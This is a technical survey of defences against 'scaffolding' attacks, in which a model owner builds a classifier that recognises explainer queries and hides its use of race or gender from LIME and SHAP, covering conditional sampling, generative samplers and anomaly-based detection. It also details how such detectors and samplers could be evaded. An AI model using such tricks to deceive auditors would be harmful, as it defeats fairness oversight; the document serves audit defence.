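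To test Neighbourhood SHAP under manipulation, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues first trained two kinds of recogniser, a random forest and boosted trees, to separate real data from hybrids. Over ten runs, both became significantly worse as the bandwidth shrank. The team then ran a scaffolding attack on COMPAS, modelled on that of Slack and colleagues, with an unrelated column as the harmless feature. At a bandwidth of 0.5, the unrelated column had no effect on the explanations, and race had a larger relative attribution than under Kernel SHAP.

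The second part covers only ten cases, which the paper describes as ten randomly sampled individuals in one place and ten runs in another, and it reports the averages in a chart. Even ten successes in ten would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate of up to 26 percent. The description also doesn't specify whether the recogniser was trained on locally weighted hybrids or only on ordinary ones. If it was trained only on ordinary ones, the setting was not white-box, and an owner who expected Neighbourhood SHAP might do better.

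COMPAS has only seven features, and closeness is harder to define in tables with more. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues used Euclidean distance but warn that it can mislead when there are many features, and they suggest a distance learned by a random forest instead. *Communities and Crime*, which has 100 features, would be a harder test.

A simpler variant selects similar rows once and uses them as the background. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) does this to explain unusual energy readings. It chooses rows by weighted cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two rows point in the same direction. The method aims to make explanations easier to interpret and more reliable, but that does not establish that they resist a deceptive model.

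### Rows that match the known features

Neighbourhood SHAP works less well if the explained case is itself unusual. Suppose the 220-square-metre house is for sale at the price of an 80-square-metre house. With the price hidden, Neighbourhood SHAP gives most weight to replacement prices close to the actual one, which come from small houses. The result is mostly large houses with very low prices, which are close to the explained house but unlike any other. Weighting the rows by size would bring in the prices of large houses and produce ordinary combinations.

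Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, weight the rows in this second way. Their empirical estimator gives a row a high weight if it matches the applicant on the features that the explainer knows:

$$D_S(x,z_j)=\sqrt{\frac{(x_S-z_{j,S})^{\top}\Sigma_S^{-1}(x_S-z_{j,S})}{|S|}},\qquad k_j=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D_S(x,z_j)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

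$\Sigma_S$ is the covariance matrix of the known features in the training data. It puts features with different units on a common scale and accounts for their correlations. If income and rent usually rise together, a row with higher income and lower rent is further away than one with both higher. Dividing by $|S|$ keeps the distance comparable as the number of known features grows.

The explainer sorts the rows by weight and keeps the top ones, for instance until they account for 90 percent of the total weight. It combines their values for the hidden features with the applicant's known values, queries the model, and computes the weighted average of the outputs. The result approximates the conditional Shapley value. As the bandwidth grows, the result approaches the marginal value of ordinary Kernel SHAP.

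A larger bandwidth uses more rows, but they match less closely. Aas and colleagues can choose the bandwidth with a statistical criterion that balances fit against flexibility, but the calculation is slow because it runs separately for every feature set and every explained case. To save time, they also tried one bandwidth for all sets of the same size, and a fixed value of 0.1 for every set. The fixed value does not suit every table. In the house example, the bandwidth of 40 square metres corresponds to a value of about 0.36. With 0.1, the house of 220 square metres would have 93 percent of the weight in its own average, and the two neighbouring houses would have nearly all the rest.

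Aas and colleagues measured accuracy on simulated data for which they could compute the true conditional Shapley values. In the test with ten skewed, dependent features, the mean absolute error was 1.182 for original Kernel SHAP and 0.307 for the empirical estimator. The lowest error, 0.199, came from using the empirical estimator when at most three features were known and a fitted Gaussian distribution otherwise.

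The Gaussian is needed because few real rows match when many features are known. With a thousand applicants and ten independent yes-or-no features, each evenly split, about one applicant on average has any given combination of all ten. With more features, most combinations have no applicants. The Shapley formula gives every set size the same total weight, so in a credit table with 25 features, sets with more than three known features account for 84 percent of each attribution's weight. The auditor would therefore rely on loose matches or a model of the data for most of the calculation.

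The choice of method can reverse an explanation. Aas and colleagues applied the combined method to a mortgage-default model with 28 features, trained on 12,696 cases. Its results agreed closely with Kernel SHAP's for two features that were almost independent of the others, but differed strongly for two that were more dependent. For one customer, the same group of features lowered the predicted risk most according to Kernel SHAP and raised it most according to the combined method. Because the true values are unknown for real data, this comparison can't show which method is more accurate.

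Aas and colleagues did not test their estimator on a manipulated model. There is reason to expect it to resist manipulation, because Lin and colleagues proved that changing a model's behavior outside the real data cannot change exact conditional values. However, the loose matches just described weaken that protection.

### Limiting the changes by rules or by geometry

In *Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models*, Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues (2022) let an expert state which inputs are possible. Their method, CLIME, takes these constraints as a logical formula, samples almost uniformly from the inputs that satisfy it, and fits a linear model as LIME does. For a table of bank customers, one constraint requires every student to be unmarried and younger than 35. Adding four such constraints replaced two of the top five features in the explanation for one customer.

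For the test under manipulation, Shrotri and colleagues instead limited how many features could change. CLIME drew only inputs within a chosen Hamming distance (the number of features in which two rows differ) of each of the applicant's three nearest neighbours. The researchers reasoned that a recogniser has difficulty telling real rows from rows that differ from them in only one or two features.

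They generated 200 explanations of a manipulated model on recidivism data. At a distance of two, race was the top feature in 60 percent of cases. At distances of five or more, the irrelevant feature was almost always on top, and with ordinary LIME it was on top in all 200. For an unmanipulated model, the ranking hardly changed with the distance. An auditor can therefore treat a large change in the ranking as a warning, even when race is never the top feature.

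A 60 percent rate is a large improvement on zero, but the attack still hid race in two explanations out of five. The recogniser was also built to detect LIME's perturbations, and Shrotri and colleagues acknowledge that more sophisticated attacks may be possible. Carmichael and Scheirer point out that an expert has to write the constraints and that the data must be discrete. An auditor would therefore have to divide income and age into bands. The method also treats every input that satisfies the formula as equally acceptable, however rare it is. *RelShap* describes an alternative that replaces the expert with a classifier trained to recognise realistic inputs, but the explanation may then depend on how good that classifier is.

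*EMaP* (Vu, Mai and Thai, 2025) uses the geometry of the data to choose perturbations. Real rows often lie near a manifold, a surface with fewer dimensions than the table has columns. For the six houses, the manifold is a straight line because size determines price. EMaP changes an input in directions at right angles to the manifold, which better preserves the overall shape of the data. A small step of this kind changes a house's ratio of price to size but not its position along the line, so large and small houses stay apart.

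Such a step leaves the manifold, so the result is realistic only if the step is small compared with the natural variation in the data. Vu and colleagues report that EMaP improves the performance of existing explainers and helps them overcome the scaffolding attack.

### Real neighbours alone

An auditor can avoid synthetic inputs completely by querying the model only on real cases similar to the applicant's. A recogniser that looks for unrealistic inputs then has nothing to find. Chakraborty and colleagues (2020) proposed an explanation method of this kind, but Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja consider it inadequate for realistic problems because the data are not dense enough around most cases. Shrotri and colleagues raise a similar objection to explainers that use only original data points. The data can become too sparse when one group is rare or when the auditor wants to look at a narrow part of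 the population. (Carmichael and Scheirer also use real neighbours, but to identify suspicious answers rather than to calculate attributions.)

A table may not contain the necessary comparison. The nearest neighbours of the 220-square-metre house are the houses of 200 and 240 square metres, which differ from it in both size and price. If the model's output also differs, these rows don't show which feature caused the difference. Adding more houses would not help as long as every price remained proportional to size.

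The same difficulty arises with gender in credit data. To isolate its effect, an auditor needs a man and a woman who match on every other feature that affects the decision. With 25 features, such pairs are rare, and the closest pair may also differ in income or employment. The auditor can try to adjust for those differences with a regression, but the result depends on the regression's assumptions. Otherwise, the auditor has to query the model on an applicant who is not in the data.

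## Drawing perturbations from generative models

A data generator can supply applicants that the table lacks. The auditor trains it on real rows, then uses it to draw new rows near the explained case or values for that case's hidden features. She queries the audited model on the results and fits the explanation as before. Because the generator must be trained on real data, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja want the law to give inspecting authorities access to the training data of sensitive models.

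### Whole rows and partly filled rows

LIME can use a generated row unchanged. The row's values all come from one draw, so they fit together as well as the generator can make them. SHAP and IME can't use the whole row, because the expected output $v(S)$ requires the applicant's own values for the features in $S$. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja's versions, gSHAP and gIME, generate a complete row but copy only the values for the features outside $S$. The query is still a hybrid input, but it now combines a real row with a generated one.

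How unrealistic that hybrid is depends on how far the generated row lies from the explained one. For the 220-square-metre house in the earlier example, a generator that samples nearby might produce a 200-square-metre house, whose price would be only slightly too low for the larger house. A generator that samples from the whole distribution can again combine the large house with the price of a small one, even if each generated house is realistic on its own. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja suspect this is why gSHAP resisted manipulation less well than their generator-based LIME. They suggest fixing the known values first and generating only the rest to match, which amounts to conditional filling.

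### CTGAN-LIME

Saito, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling*, replaced LIME's noise with samples from a generative adversarial network. Such a network has two parts that train against each other. The generator $g$ turns random numbers into rows, and the discriminator $d$ scores rows for realism. Saito and colleagues used CTGAN, a version for tables that mix categories and amounts. Its generator receives random numbers $z$ and a condition $m$, a string of ones and zeros that marks the desired categories. In the standard form of this training, the discriminator minimises

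$$\mathbb E\bigl[d(g(z,m))\bigr]-\mathbb E\bigl[d(x)\bigr]+\lambda\,\mathbb E\Bigl[\bigl(\lVert\nabla_{\hat x}d(\hat x)\rVert_2-1\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

The first two terms push the scores of generated rows down and those of real rows up. The third, computed at points $\hat x$ between real and generated rows, keeps the score from changing too abruptly. Training the generator instead pushes the scores of generated rows up.

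To explain a decision about a person, CTGAN-LIME sets the condition to that person's categories, so that the samples resemble the person. It can then discard every sample whose discriminator score falls below a threshold $\tau$. This filter does roughly what the manipulated model's recogniser does, but the auditor uses it to remove the least convincing samples before the model receives them. The discriminator's scores have no natural scale, so the auditor has to choose $\tau$ by comparison with the scores of real rows.

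The condition creates a problem that Saito and colleagues do not discuss. If race is one of the conditioned columns and the generator follows the condition exactly, every sample around a Black defendant also describes a Black defendant, and no regression can estimate the effect of a column that never varies. Race ranked first in nearly all of their COMPAS explanations, so it must have varied in the samples, perhaps because the generator follows its condition only loosely. An auditor who builds such a sampler should leave the sensitive feature out of the condition.

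Saito and colleagues tested the method on the three standard datasets with two scaffolding attacks. In the black-box setting, the recogniser had learned to detect ordinary LIME noise. In the white-box setting, it had learned from samples of the auditor's own CTGAN. These are the top-1 rates in percent:

| Data set | Setting | LIME | CTGAN-LIME | CTGAN-LIME with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | black-box | 0 | 99.74 | 99.94 |
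| COMPAS | white-box | 0 | 82.70 | 84.33 |
| German Credit | black-box | 0 | 61.20 | 60.80 |
| German Credit | white-box | 0 | 16.80 | 28.80 |
| Communities and Crime | black-box | 0 | 2.20 | 7.01 |
| Communities and Crime | white-box | 0 | 0.60 | 6.21 |

On COMPAS the defence works even against an owner who has the generator, but on German Credit the same owner hides gender in about seven out of ten explanations. The German Credit percentages are all multiples of 0.4, which is consistent with 250 explained applicants, so the filter raised the white-box count from 42 to 72, more than sampling noise would produce. The black-box difference of 0.4 points corresponds to one applicant. Results from the two papers are not directly comparable because Saito and colleagues used nine features on German Credit, while Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja count 25.

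The white-box figures may overstate how well the filter works. The paper assumes that the model's owner has full access to the generator but does not mention access to the discriminator or the threshold. If the recogniser was trained on unfiltered samples, an owner who filtered them in the same way could probably train a better one.

On Communities and Crime, the top-1 rate captures little of the filter's effect. With the filter, the share of white residents was among the ten highest-ranked of 100 features in 83.97 percent of black-box explanations and 83.17 percent of white-box ones. The figure for LIME was about 9 percent in both settings, and a random ranking would give 10. The filter therefore moved the sensitive feature close to the top, usually without ranking it first. This is probably because realistic samples preserve the correlations between columns, so a linear regression can assign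 importance to columns that vary with the share of white residents instead of to the share itself. The black-box result supports this explanation, since the recogniser in that setting had not been trained on CTGAN samples and the feature still ranked first in only 7 percent of cases. Explaining the openly biased model with the same samples would show whether the explanation is correct, but Saito and colleagues do not report that control.

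The looser top-5 measure is much less useful on German Credit, because a random ranking puts gender among the top five of nine features 56 percent of the time. In the white-box setting, the top-5 rate was 64.80 percent for LIME and 65.00 percent for filtered CTGAN-LIME, although their top-1 rates were 0 and 28.80 percent.

Saito and colleagues also checked whether the new samples made ordinary explanations worse. They took the real cases that match the features an explanation names and measured precision, the share of those cases for which the model makes the same prediction. CTGAN-LIME's precision was 73.27 percent on COMPAS, 77.89 percent on German Credit and 80.64 percent on Communities and Crime, each within about three percentage points of LIME's.

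### Autoencoders, radial-basis networks and trees

Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja used three other generators, which differ mainly in how they keep samples near a given applicant. The tree ensemble performed best in their cross-tests against manipulated models.

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses a row into a short list of numbers, its latent code, and the decoder reconstructs the row from that code. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder maps each row to a normal distribution of codes, so that codes between those of real rows can also be used to generate new rows. The generator in this study adds Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off randomly chosen decoder units on every pass. The auditor encodes the applicant once and decodes the same code many times, and each pass returns a slightly different row that resembles the applicant.

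This keeps the samples near the applicant automatically, but the dropout rate needs tuning. With too little dropout, the decoder returns near-copies of the applicant, and with too much, it returns rows that don't resemble any real person. The autoencoder made LIME, SHAP and IME less robust than the other two generators did. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja conclude that they probably chose its parameters badly, and they recommend further work on setting these parameters automatically for each dataset.

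A radial-basis-function network covers the data with bell-shaped units, each centred on a region of the table. After training, each unit defines a normal distribution from which the generator can draw rows. On the six houses, one unit might cover the three small ones and another the three large ones. Even if size and price varied independently within each unit, a large house would still get a price typical of large houses. However, this generator can't sample around a chosen applicant. For LIME, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja relied on the proximity weight to discount distant rows. For SHAP, they drew one background for all applicants, which brings back the mismatched hybrids.

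The tree ensemble builds a set of random decision trees on the data. To generate a row, it picks a tree and follows a path from the root to a leaf, setting the values of the features that the path tests. At the leaf, it draws the remaining values independently from the real rows there, on the assumption that the path has captured the dependencies between features. It can also fill some of the remaining values by switching to another randomly chosen tree.

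Suppose a tree splits the six houses once, at 150 square metres. The generator then draws size and price independently from the three houses in one leaf. A house of 200 square metres can get the price of one of 240, which is 20 percent too high. Without the split, a house of 60 square metres could get that price, which is four times what it should be. More splits would reduce the mismatch, but when leaves have very few rows, the generator reproduces the training data. In a table with 100 columns, one path through the tree tests only some of them, so the generator preserves many dependencies only through which rows share a leaf.

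The ensemble can draw rows from the whole distribution (the global form) or generate them around the explained case (the fill-in form). Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja used the global form for LIME, both forms for SHAP and the fill-in form for IME. The fill-in form doesn't condition exactly on the known features, because in the published procedure the generator produces a row near the explained case before the explainer picks which values to copy from it.

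### Flows and diffusion in POMELO

*POMELO* (Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2026) applies the idea to images. Ordinary LIME blanks out random segments of an image and rarely removes all the parts of one object together. POMELO uses a generative model to alter the whole image, so that features that belong together change together.

Ademi and colleagues set three criteria for a sampler. Distribution alignment means the altered copies of a realistic input are also realistic. Diversity means the copies vary in many directions and lead the model to different decisions. Locality means they stay near the original. A sampler that always returned the original input would satisfy alignment and locality perfectly but have no diversity, so the regression would have no variation to fit. Greater diversity usually requires larger changes, which reduce locality.

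The first of their samplers is a normalizing flow, a chain of invertible functions that converts normally distributed noise into pictures. Because every function is invertible, the flow can also convert the explained picture $x$ into its latent code $z$. POMELO mixes this code with a random one, $z^*$, and converts the result back into a picture:

$$\tilde z=(1-\lambda)\odot z+\lambda\odot z^*$$

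The symbol $\odot$ means that each coordinate has its own mixing factor, drawn from a normal distribution with $\mu=0.5$ and $\sigma=0.3$. A larger $\mu$ moves the samples further from the original.

The second sampler is a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into a picture by removing a little noise at each step. POMELO uses a variant whose steps can run in both directions without randomness. It first converts the picture into noise in 50 steps. Reversing those steps exactly would restore the picture almost perfectly, but POMELO adds a little fresh noise at each reverse step, which produces a related but different picture. The parameter $\eta$ controls how much noise is added. A value of 0 restores the original, 1 gives an ordinary random diffusion process, and Ademi and colleagues chose 0.4. They chose $\eta$ and the number of steps by looking at sample pictures, since a systematic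 search would have taken too much computation.

Every segment now changes at least a little, so LIME's coding of segments as present or absent no longer applies. POMELO instead gives each segment a score of 1 if its pixels are unchanged and lower scores for larger changes. It then fits LIME's linear model using those scores. The method needs class probabilities from the model being explained, so an auditor who sees only final decisions cannot use it.

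The experiments used celebrity portraits from the CelebA dataset and a network that classifies hair colour. To measure alignment, Ademi and colleagues computed how far each picture's features lie from those of the training pictures. Untouched validation pictures scored 413 on average. The flow scored 398 and the diffusion model 415, while greying out segments scored 611 and blacking them out 717. Unrelated pictures of animals and vehicles scored 640. Blacking out also biased the classifier's answers, because it often took the black patches for black hair. The diffusion model had the highest diversity, but the explanations based on the flow best matched hand-drawn outlines of the hair.

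Ademi and colleagues also tested fidelity by removing the most important pixels and recording the change in output. Each sampler did best when the test replaced pixels the same way the sampler did. The researchers declined to draw firm conclusions from the results.

They cite attacks on explanations as a motivation but did not test a manipulated model. The alignment scores cannot replace such a test, because segments filled with their mean colour scored 423, close to the diffusion model's score, even though a program could easily learn to detect flat patches.

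There is also a specific reason to doubt the flow. If its latent codes for real pictures have unit variance in every coordinate, as the training intends, the mixed codes have an average squared coordinate of

$$\mathbb E\bigl[(1-\lambda)^2\bigr]+\mathbb E\bigl[\lambda^2\bigr]=2\,(0.5^2+0.3^2)=0.68$$

rather than 1. The pictures in the experiment have 64 by 64 pixels in three colours, or 12,288 coordinates. Over so many coordinates, the average for a random code stays within a few hundredths of 1, so an owner with the same flow could separate nearly all samples from real pictures by this number alone. The flow's score of 398, below that of real pictures, also suggests samples that are slightly too typical. Rescaling the mixed codes would remove this particular clue.

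### Inpainting for images

Inpainting is the image counterpart of filling in hidden features. The explainer removes a region of the image, and a generative model fills it with plausible content. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen added an inpainter to LIME and two other explanation methods, and changed little or nothing else in each method.

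In one of their examples, a classifier gave a photograph of a freight car a probability of 0.832 for the correct class. When LIME greyed out the background and left the car visible, the probability fell to 0.003, so the explanation would attribute almost the entire decision to the background. Inpainting the background instead gave a probability of 0.898, which suggests that the grey filling caused the drop.

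Agarwal and Nguyen also removed the birds from 1,000 photographs and counted how often a second classifier still named the right species. It did so for 26.4 percent of the photographs when the bird was blurred, 13.3 percent when it was greyed out and 8.9 percent when it was replaced with inpainted background. Random noise lowered the figure further, to 4.4 percent, but it leaves an obvious bird-shaped patch, which is the kind of cue a recogniser would use.

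The inpainter failed at the opposite task of generating a background from only the bird, producing scenery with feathers and beaks in it. It had been trained to fill gaps using the surrounding scene, which was missing here. Shapley methods can have the same problem because they hide every possible combination of features, including ones that leave almost nothing visible.

### Learned models that fill in table columns

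For tabular data, several models can fill in any set of hidden features from the known ones. The best studied is VAEAC, a variational autoencoder trained on rows with randomly hidden values. Newer work also uses tabular foundation models, which need no training on the auditor's data. The best known is TabPFN, a network that takes a table of examples as part of its input and predicts a missing column in one pass. *TabPFN* (2025) reports training it on about 130 million synthetic datasets.

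To use TabPFN as a sampler, the auditor fixes the applicant's known values and has TabPFN predict the hidden columns one after another. *One Pipeline, Many Transformers* (2025) describes an extension by TabPFN's developers that repeatedly fills missing cells in this way. An error in an early column can carry over into later ones. *From Data to Program* (2026) found that the probability densities TabPFN assigns to rows do not integrate to one. An auditor should therefore not treat such a density as a calibrated measure of how realistic a row is, for instance when setting a threshold for a filter.

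In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, Olsen and Christensen (2026) query the audited model only on real rows, instead of using TabPFN to generate new ones. For each set $S$, TabPFN learns to predict the model's output from the features in $S$ alone. This prediction directly estimates the conditional expectation $v(S)$.

This has a consequence for manipulation that Olsen and Christensen do not discuss. The audited model never receives a hybrid input, so it has no perturbations to recognise. If the manipulated model and the openly biased one agree on every row in the auditor's table and on the explained case, the regressions start from identical data. With the same random settings, they then produce identical attributions, even if they estimate $v(S)$ badly. An exact conditional sampler gives the same protection, but here the protection does not depend on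 the quality of a generator. If the recogniser mistakes real rows for perturbations, some harmless answers still enter the data. The attributions are conditional Shapley values, which can credit features that the model doesn't use.

A method that resists manipulation is of little use if its estimates are poor for every model. Olsen and Christensen measured the squared gap between the model's output and the estimated $v(S)$, averaged over rows and feature sets. On seven strongly correlated measurements of abalone, filling hidden values independently gave an error of 8.68. VAEAC reduced it to 1.18 and TabPFN to about 1.14. TabPFN also did best on two of the other four tables.

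TabPFN did badly on a wine dataset, where the model being explained was a random forest. Its error was between 0.129 and 0.145, compared with 0.071 for the best method and 0.145 for independent filling. Olsen and Christensen attribute such results to the abrupt steps in a forest's output, which TabPFN tends to smooth, and they advise explaining such models with tree-based regressions. This matters for credit audits because many credit models are built from trees.

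TabPFN's failures also resemble those of the image inpainter. Olsen and Christensen tried a shortcut in which TabPFN received the full table once and then had to treat whole columns as missing. With one version, the abalone error rose from about 1.14 to between 5 and 6. They suspect that TabPFN's training data rarely contained entirely empty columns. Adding examples with the right columns missing brought the error down to about 1.2.

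Newer generators do not always give better attributions. *MotionBench-XAI* (Papillon, Cornelis and Miolane, 2026) compared VAEAC with a flow-matching model, a close relative of diffusion, on artificial motion data with known Shapley values. It divided each sequence into time windows and measured error as one minus the correlation between estimated and true attributions. On the three datasets without periodic movement, the error was 0.10 to 0.16 for VAEAC and 0.29 to 0.41 for flow matching. Flow matching did about as well as marginal filling, although marginal filling had a different target. With smaller units that combined body joints and time windows, VAEAC lost its advantage over marginal filling on two of the three datasets.

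Papillon and colleagues average several random fillings into one input and query the model once. This would be a mistake in an audit, because averaging a filling that shows a man with one that shows a woman produces a blend of the two, which any recogniser would detect. An auditor should query the model on each filling separately and average the outputs. Neither of these two studies included a manipulated model.

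### Lost dependencies and badly chosen distances

Exact rules between columns are hard for all these generators to reproduce. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja attribute their poor LIME results on the Communities and Crime dataset to such rules, since the shares of the population groups must add up to one. A recogniser can learn to approximate this rule even though a generator is unlikely to reproduce it.

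Small errors are enough to reveal that a row was generated. Suppose a generator produces three shares that should add up to one, each with an independent error of standard deviation 0.02. Their sum then has a standard deviation of about 0.035. If real rows add up to one within 0.001, only about 2 percent of the generated rows do too. A recogniser that tests the sum catches the other 98 percent, even though each share looks ordinary on its own.

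The auditor can make the shares in a generated row add up correctly by generating all but one and computing the last as the remainder. This is not enough for SHAP and IME, because copying a single share into the explained row breaks the sum again. She would have to hide and reveal the linked shares together, as one feature. In the motion data of Papillon and colleagues, the choice of such groups mattered more than the method for filling in hidden values. But the explanation would then give one attribution to the whole group, so she could no longer isolate the sensitive feature, the share of white residents.

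Samples can also lie too close to the explained case. Suppose a generator trained on credit data produces men in only 1 percent of its samples around a female applicant. The standard error of LIME's coefficient for gender is then about five times as large as it would be if half of the same number of samples were men. In gSHAP, the attribution to gender shrinks towards zero, as the attribution to race did under Neighbourhood SHAP with a narrow bandwidth.

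Samples too far from the instance being explained produce mismatched hybrids in SHAP and IME. LIME gives such samples almost no weight, so its regression on thousands of generated rows may in effect depend on only a handful of them.

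## Detecting manipulation and filtering out suspect answers

An auditor can also keep the explainer's ordinary perturbations and examine the model's answers to them. When a manipulated model classifies a query as coming from the explainer and applies its harmless rule, the answer often differs from those that similar real applicants received. Carmichael and Scheirer use these differences to decide whether a model is manipulated and to remove suspect answers before calculating an explanation.

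### When an answer is unusual

Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, so it would flag most of LIME's queries whether or not the model's answers were manipulated. Conditional anomaly detection asks whether an answer is unusual for the input that produced it. *Conditional Anomaly Detection with Soft Harmonic Functions* (Valko, Kveton and colleagues, 2026) describes this as using one set of variables as the context for judging another. For example, a refused loan is unusual if the bank approved nearly everyone with a similar application, even though a refusal is not unusual in itself. Formally, the answer $y$ to an input $x$ is an anomaly if $P(y\mid x)$ is below a chosen threshold $\tau$.

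The auditor has to estimate this probability. She sends a sample of real cases to the model and records the answers as her standard of normal behaviour. This works because the owner wants the model to apply its biased rule to real people, so most of the recorded answers follow that rule.

### The nearest-neighbour score

Carmichael and Scheirer's detector, KNN-CAD, finds the real cases closest to a query and compares their answers with the query's answer. The score is

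$$s=\frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}}+d_{\text{same}}}$$

where $d_{\text{same}}$ summarises the distances to neighbours with the same answer as the query, and $d_{\text{other}}$ the distances to neighbours with a different answer. The summary can be the smallest, mean, median or largest distance. If no neighbour has a given answer, the corresponding distance is infinite. The score is therefore 1 if all neighbours agree with the query's answer and 0 if none do, and low scores are suspicious.

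Suppose the model approves a perturbed application whose five nearest real applicants are at distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The bank refused the three closest and approved the other two. If we summarize each group by its largest distance, $d_{\text{same}}=6$ and $d_{\text{other}}=3$, so the approval scores $3/9$, or 0.33. A refusal would have scored $6/9$, or 0.67.

The experiments used 15 neighbours and the largest distance, according to the settings in the appendix to Carmichael and Scheirer. This choice can give a perverse result when the neighbours disagree. If the bank refused 14 of the 15 neighbours, at distances from 1 to 6, and approved one, at distance 3, a refusal would score only 0.33, because the furthest refused neighbour is twice as far away as the approved one. With the smallest distance, it would score 0.75. In the appendix's tests on Communities and Crime, the smallest distance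 also separated manipulated from honest models best, although it began to fail for SHAP in one configuration with more than 50 neighbours.

To set the threshold, the auditor scores her own real rows and takes a low percentile, such as the tenth. The published procedure compares these rows with a set that includes them, so each row counts as its own neighbour. A row that disagrees with all 14 other neighbours would then have $d_{\text{same}}=0$ and a perfect score of 1. An auditor who implements the method should exclude each row from its own neighbours.

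### Testing a model for manipulation

CAD-Detect compares the scores of perturbed queries with those of real rows. The auditor fits KNN-CAD on 90 percent of her real rows and scores the remaining 10 percent. She then generates perturbations around those held-out rows and scores the model's answers to them. For each group, she measures the area under the cumulative distribution of the scores. The test statistic $\Delta$ is the area for the perturbations minus the area for the real rows.

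The statistic has a simpler reading. Scores run from 0 to 1, and over that range the area under a cumulative distribution equals 1 minus the mean. Hence

$$\Delta=\bar s_{\text{real}}-\bar s_{\text{perturbed}}$$

If real rows average 0.90 and perturbed ones 0.70, then $\Delta=0.20$. The auditor declares the model manipulated if $\Delta$ reaches a threshold she has set.

Carmichael and Scheirer tested this on the three standard datasets with LIME and SHAP. The manipulated models used a random forest as the recogniser, and their harmless rule depended on one feature or a combination of two. The table gives the mean $\Delta$ for each model.

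| Data set | Explainer | No manipulation | One harmless feature | Two harmless features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | LIME | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| German Credit | LIME | 0.07 | 0.18 | not tested |
| Communities and Crime | LIME | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| COMPAS | SHAP | −0.02 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| German Credit | SHAP | −0.05 | 0.12 | not tested |
| Communities and Crime | SHAP | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

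With SHAP, any threshold from 0.00 to 0.12 caught all five manipulated models and cleared all three honest ones. With LIME, only thresholds from 0.11 to 0.12 did. LIME's queries lie so far from real data that even an honest model's answers often differ from those of the nearest real cases. This distance helps the owner recognise the queries, but it also makes it harder for the auditor to tell what a normal answer would be.

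The LIME margin is too narrow to rely on. Over ten trials, the standard deviation of $\Delta$ was about 0.01 for both the honest COMPAS model, at 0.11, and the manipulated Communities and Crime models, at 0.12. If the values vary normally, a threshold of 0.115 would wrongly flag the honest model in about three trials out of ten and miss each manipulated model equally often. With SHAP, a threshold of 0.06 is about six standard deviations from the nearest value on either side.

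An auditor also has to choose the threshold without knowing whether the model is manipulated, whereas the researchers could set theirs using models whose status they knew. On COMPAS alone, any threshold between 0.11 and 0.30 would work for LIME, but the value of $\Delta$ for honest models differs between datasets. She could estimate it for her own data by training several honest models and computing $\Delta$ for each. These should resemble the audited model as closely as possible, because the decision rules in the published tests used only one or two features and a real credit model may behave less regularly. Three honest models are also a very small sample. Even if they were chosen at random, zero false alarms would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a false-alarm rate of up to 63 percent.

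### Discarding and redrawing

CAD-Defend applies the score to one explanation at a time. The explainer draws its usual perturbations, queries the model and scores every answer. It discards the queries whose answers score at or below the threshold, draws replacements and repeats this until enough queries pass. It then fits the explanation to those queries. If too few pass, the auditor can limit the number of rounds or lower the threshold.

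Carmichael and Scheirer compared the defended attributions of each manipulated model with ordinary attributions of the unmanipulated one. The mean squared difference, which they call infidelity, was between 0.00 and 0.05 in all ten tests. However, this measure averages over all features, most of which neither rule uses, so a value near zero is weak evidence that the defence worked on Communities and Crime. If an attack on a table with 100 features moved an attribution of 0.42 from race to an irrelevant feature, as happened to one COMPAS defendant in the original experiment, the mean squared difference would be $2\times0.42^2/100$, or 0.0035, which rounds to 0.00.

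Rankings are more informative. Carmichael and Scheirer computed a rank correlation between each explanation and the features that the model uses. The correlation is low even without manipulation, partly because the explainer also has to order the many features that the model ignores. For LIME on COMPAS, it was 0.31 without manipulation and fell to 0.23 or 0.10 under attack, depending on the harmless rule. With the defence, it rose to 0.30 and 0.31. For SHAP on German Credit, it fell from 0.24 to 0.12 under attack and rose to 0.27 with the defence. The defence also returned the sensitive feature to the top of most explanations, except for LIME on Communities and Crime with one harmless feature, where the sensitive feature rose only to second place.

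Carmichael and Scheirer don't explain the exception, but the earlier example with race $r$ and an irrelevant feature $u$ suggests a possible cause. Suppose the model detects every perturbed query and outputs $u$ for it, but outputs $r$ for real people. If a query's neighbours share its value of $r$, the filter keeps the query only when $u=r$. In all the surviving queries, $r$ and $u$ are then identical, and no regression can separate their effects. When the harmless rule combines two irrelevant features, neither alone has to match race, so the explanation attributes the answers to race.

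The results fit this explanation. In all four comparisons, infidelity was lower with two harmless features than with one, and for LIME on COMPAS it fell from 0.05 to 0.00. An auditor can look for the problem by checking whether the sensitive feature correlates with another feature among the queries left after filtering but not among the original draws.

### What the queries cost

The running time of CAD-Defend for one explanation is

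$$O\bigl(R\,n_p\,(k\log n_p+T_f)\bigr)$$

where $n_p$ is the number of perturbations, $k$ the number of neighbours, $R$ the number of rounds and $T_f$ the time for one query to the audited model. CAD-Detect takes $O\bigl(N n_p(k\log(N n_p)+T_f)\bigr)$ for $N$ real cases. The term with the logarithm is the search for neighbours, which the auditor runs on her own computer and which takes very little time per query. $T_f$ covers running a large model, and often also sending a request over a network and waiting for the reply, so it accounts for nearly all the time.

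The filter can be applied to a query only after the model has answered it, so the auditor has to send more queries than she keeps. If the filter discards a share $s$ in every round, she needs about $n_p/(1-s)$ queries to keep $n_p$. For LIME's usual 5,000 perturbations, that means 10,000 queries if the filter discards half and 50,000 if it discards 90%. At one query per second, 50,000 queries take almost 14 hours for a single applicant. CTGAN-LIME's filter avoids these extra queries because it works before the model is queried.

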